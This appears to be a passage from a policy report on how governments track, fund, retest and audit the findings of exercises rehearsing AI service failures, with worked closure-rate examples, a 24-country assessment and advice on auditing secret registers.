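
| Field | What to write | Evidence that someone else can check |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | What failed, when, and how serious it was, in the evaluators' words | Evaluators' notes |
| Owner | A post-holder and a deputy | Their signed acceptance |
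| Due date | The original date and every later extension | Earlier versions of the register |
| Budget line | The account, the sum, and who may spend it | The approved budget |
| Contract | The supplier, its response time, and the expiry date | The signed contract |
| Legal basis | The statute, delegation or clause that allows the action | The text itself |
| Retest date | The type of exercise and the result that counts as a pass | The exercise plan |
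| Evidence of closure | The retest result, and who judged it | The evaluators' record |

If a finding needs no money or contract, the owner should write "none needed" and have the finance or procurement office confirm it, because an empty cell could also mean that nobody has asked. The register should include the expiry date because a closed finding can reopen. If the county's retainer for call-takers lapses in 2029, its plan no longer passes the test for resources, even though it passed the drill in 2027.

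The owner of a finding should not decide whether it is closed. FEMA's tracking programme had a similar rule, which barred facilitators from leading after-action reviews in their own regions. Officials abandoned the rule for lack of travel money, though the DHS inspector general did not think the travel costs were a great burden. One regional official told the inspector general's office that local facilitators led about 90% of his region's reviews.

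Congress once required a more demanding check, in which the inspector general reviewed what Homeland Security had changed after a large 2007 terrorism exercise. DHS OIG's *FEMA's Implementation of Recommendations from Top Officials 4* (2010) examined how far the corrective actions had shaped the next national exercise, in 2009. A legislature that pays for an AI exercise could order the same review in advance, so that the organisers know from the start that auditors will check what changed.

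### Twenty findings, one tested remedy

Suppose a state rehearses the failure of an AI service that processes benefit claims, and evaluators record 20 findings. Eighteen months later, an auditor reviews the register.

| Step | What counts | Findings | Share of the previous step | Share of all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | Evaluators recorded it | 20 | | 100% |
| Accepted | The state agreed in writing to fix it | 16 | 80% | 80% |
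| Assigned | A named post-holder has a due date | 10 | 62.5% | 50% |
| Funded | Someone may spend an approved sum | 4 | 40% | 20% |
| Resourced | Staff, equipment, contracts and legal authority are in place | 3 | 75% | 15% |
| Retested | The remedy passed a test it could have failed | 1 | 33.3% | 5% |

The overall rate is the product of the rates for the five steps: 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.333 = 0.05, or 5%. If a governor truthfully announced that the state had accepted 80% of the findings, most listeners would probably assume that it had fixed 80% of the problems.

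The rates also help the state decide what to do next. Two remedies are in place but untested, so a few days of exercises could raise the result from 5% to 15% if both passed. Retesting cannot raise it above that, because only three remedies are in place. If the legislature instead funded all ten assigned findings, and the later steps went as before, two or three would pass, or about 13%. If the state did both and every remedy passed, the total would be seven or eight. The state should run the retests now and put most of its effort into the budget.

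These figures treat all findings as equally important. If the one tested remedy is a new phone list, and the state hasn't funded staff to process claims by hand, 5% overstates its progress. The state should report the most serious findings separately. It should also give a written reason for rejecting each of the other four, because the evaluators may have been wrong, or the remedy may have been too expensive.

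### How long closure takes

A closure rate also depends on how old the findings are. DHS OIG (2021) reported that FEMA had not implemented 98 of the inspector general's 115 recommendations by September 2020, an implementation rate of 15%. But 74 of the 98 were less than six months old, and excluding them raises the rate to 41% (17 of 41). This slightly overstates FEMA's rate, because it drops the recent recommendations that were still open but keeps any recent ones that FEMA had already implemented.

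A time-to-closure curve handles this problem more fairly. It shows the share of findings still open at each age, and counts each finding only for the time it could be observed. Suppose the state held one exercise a year ago and another six months ago, with 20 findings each. It closed four findings from each exercise within six months, and another four from the first exercise in the next six. Overall, the state has closed 12 of the 40 findings, or 30%.

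To draw the curve, the state first looks at all 40 findings over their first six months. Eight closed, so 80% were still open. Only the first exercise's findings are old enough to count in the next six months. Sixteen of them were still open when that period began and four closed during it, so 75% stayed open. Multiplying 80% by 75% gives 60% still open after a year, and 40% closed. The simple rate of 30% was lower only because half the findings were less than a year old.

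The shape of the curve can also suggest why findings stay open. If it falls quickly for three months and then flattens, the state has probably fixed the phone lists and left everything that needed a budget. A curve that drops after each budget round suggests that funding is the main cause of delay. The state should draw separate curves for funding and retests, because a single curve for "closed" would count a signed memo the same as a successful drill. It should also record withdrawn findings separately. If GAO's 16 withdrawn biodefence recommendations were counted as ordinary closures, the curve would fall to zero even though none had been implemented.

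### How people game the rate

A manager whose bosses watch the closure rate can raise it without making anyone safer. She can split an easy finding into five, or reword "nobody can disconnect the service" as "review the disconnection procedure", a task that one meeting would complete. She can postpone due dates so that nothing is late, or choose a quiet weekday for the retest. She may do some of this in good faith, because vague tasks and extra time often seem reasonable to busy staff.

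Most of these tricks depend on changing the list after the exercise. The evaluators should finalize the wording and number of findings before the owners start treating them as targets, and the register should keep the original due date beside the current one. Publishing the count at every step also helps, because a manager who inflates the number of accepted findings lowers the share she has funded.

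Auditors can unintentionally encourage closing recommendations on weak evidence. In an earlier case, GAO wanted FEMA to issue reports on national exercises within six months. It closed the recommendation after FEMA wrote new procedures and officials cited one draft sent out for comment within 60 days. This showed some progress, but one draft is a small sample. An auditor who waited for three on-time reports in a row would close fewer recommendations but have stronger evidence for each closure.

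### An assessment of 24 countries

The closest thing to an international count for AI is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November by the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing. Researchers assessed public evidence from 24 countries, including the United States, China, Britain, India and Brazil. About 40% had "relatively stable arrangements" for responding to AI incidents, recovering from them and learning from them. Seven countries (fewer than 30%) had such arrangements for sharing information about AI risks across borders and running joint exercises, and only six had them for reporting incidents and near misses.

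The scoring starts with 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether an emergency plan covers AI. The researchers looked for laws, official notices, exercise reports and similar documents up to 31 August 2026, and counted only exercises and responses from January 2024 onwards. They grouped the answers under 22 indicators and gave each indicator one of five grades, from S (highest) to D. Grades S and A count as relatively stable. Each grade requires particular combinations of answers, so a country cannot make up for a missing emergency plan by issuing a lot of guidance.

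To earn an A for incident response, a country needs three things:

- an emergency plan or procedure that covers AI;
- formal coordination between agencies, a review after an incident, or a record of recovery;
- either an exercise with an AI scenario or a response to a real AI incident.

A country could therefore earn an A without ever holding an exercise, and neither an A nor an S requires approved funding, a supplier or a retested fix. The 40% is best read as the share of countries with a plan and some practice. The share with a funded and pre-committed plan is probably much lower.

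The rules for joint exercises are stricter. To get an A, a country must have taken part in a multinational exercise with an AI scenario and have an agreement on sharing information or a joint warning with a foreign agency. So at least seven of the 24 countries have rehearsed an AI emergency with other countries since 2024, but the indicator doesn't measure whether any of them acted on the findings.

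The counts may be too low for two reasons. The researchers recorded "no" when they found no public evidence, which they acknowledge does not show that an arrangement doesn't exist. They also required rules to mention AI specifically, so a country with a well-funded disaster plan for any kind of failure might score badly, even though a general plan is often the better choice. However, the researchers chose countries partly because public information was available, so a random selection of countries would probably do worse.

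The organisation's contributors include AI companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, and academics from a Chinese and a British university led the work. The current edition does not rank countries or give them overall scores, which limits favouritism but also makes it hard for legislators to see what their own government lacks. Next year's edition could ask whether a government has approved money that officials may spend during an AI incident, and whether it has retested a weakness from an earlier exercise.

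### Secret findings

Some of the evidence for a register must stay secret because it would help an attacker. Outsiders then cannot check whether the remedy fits the finding, the contract covers enough people, or the retest was difficult.

Secrecy can also be an excuse for missing records. GAO has legal powers to obtain government documents, but it got after-action reports or similar papers for only 42 of the 74 biological exercises it reviewed. Agencies said they had not written a report, could not find one, or did not know who could release it. GAO obtained documents for 18 of 24 exercises about deliberate attacks (75%), but for only 11 of 22 about natural influenza (50%). If classification were the main obstacle, reports on attacks should have been the hardest to get. Poor record-keeping seems to explain the missing documents at least as much as secrecy does.

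Organisations can often publish more than they do. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024) appeared five months after an exercise in which more than 2,200 people responded to simulated attacks on cloud computing services. One of its eight findings is that participants poorly understood how the federal government coordinates its response to a major cyber incident. Readers can trace that finding to CISA's update of the national response plan, which was still a draft two years later. People outside the Army cannot trace the 19 items from its AI exercise in this way. An agency can withhold only the dangerous details, as FEMA did in 2019 when it withheld descriptions of two of its nine disaster scenarios and published the rest.

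If a register must stay secret, an auditor with the right clearance could read all of it and publish only the counts. In the invented state, she would attest that evaluators recorded 20 findings, that officials may spend approved money on four of them, and that one remedy passed a retest that she or an independent evaluator attended. She would also report how old the open findings are, how many are serious, and what she was not allowed to see. An attacker could not learn from this which weakness remains. An agency with only two or three findings might have to combine several exercises, because even a count could then reveal sensitive information.

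The auditor also needs to know that nobody has removed an awkward finding before she arrives. The evaluators could give her a sealed copy of the list on the day they finish it. They could also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file. The code reveals nothing useful about the contents, but it would change if anyone later altered the file.

She doesn't need to check every closure in a large register. Suppose an agency has marked 60 findings as closed and six of those closures are false. If she checks 10 at random, she has a 68% chance of finding at least one false closure. Checking 20 raises the chance to 92%. With a register as small as the state's, she should check them all.

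The auditors whom AI companies must hire under the White House Accord could give this kind of statement if the companies let them see exercise findings as well as technical controls. The company would still pay the auditor and might narrow the scope, as OpenAI did when it limited METR's investigation to the events of one week. Every statement should therefore describe its scope in the first paragraph. An auditor who sees only the findings a company chose to register can confirm that those are closed but cannot tell the public how many others the exercise produced.
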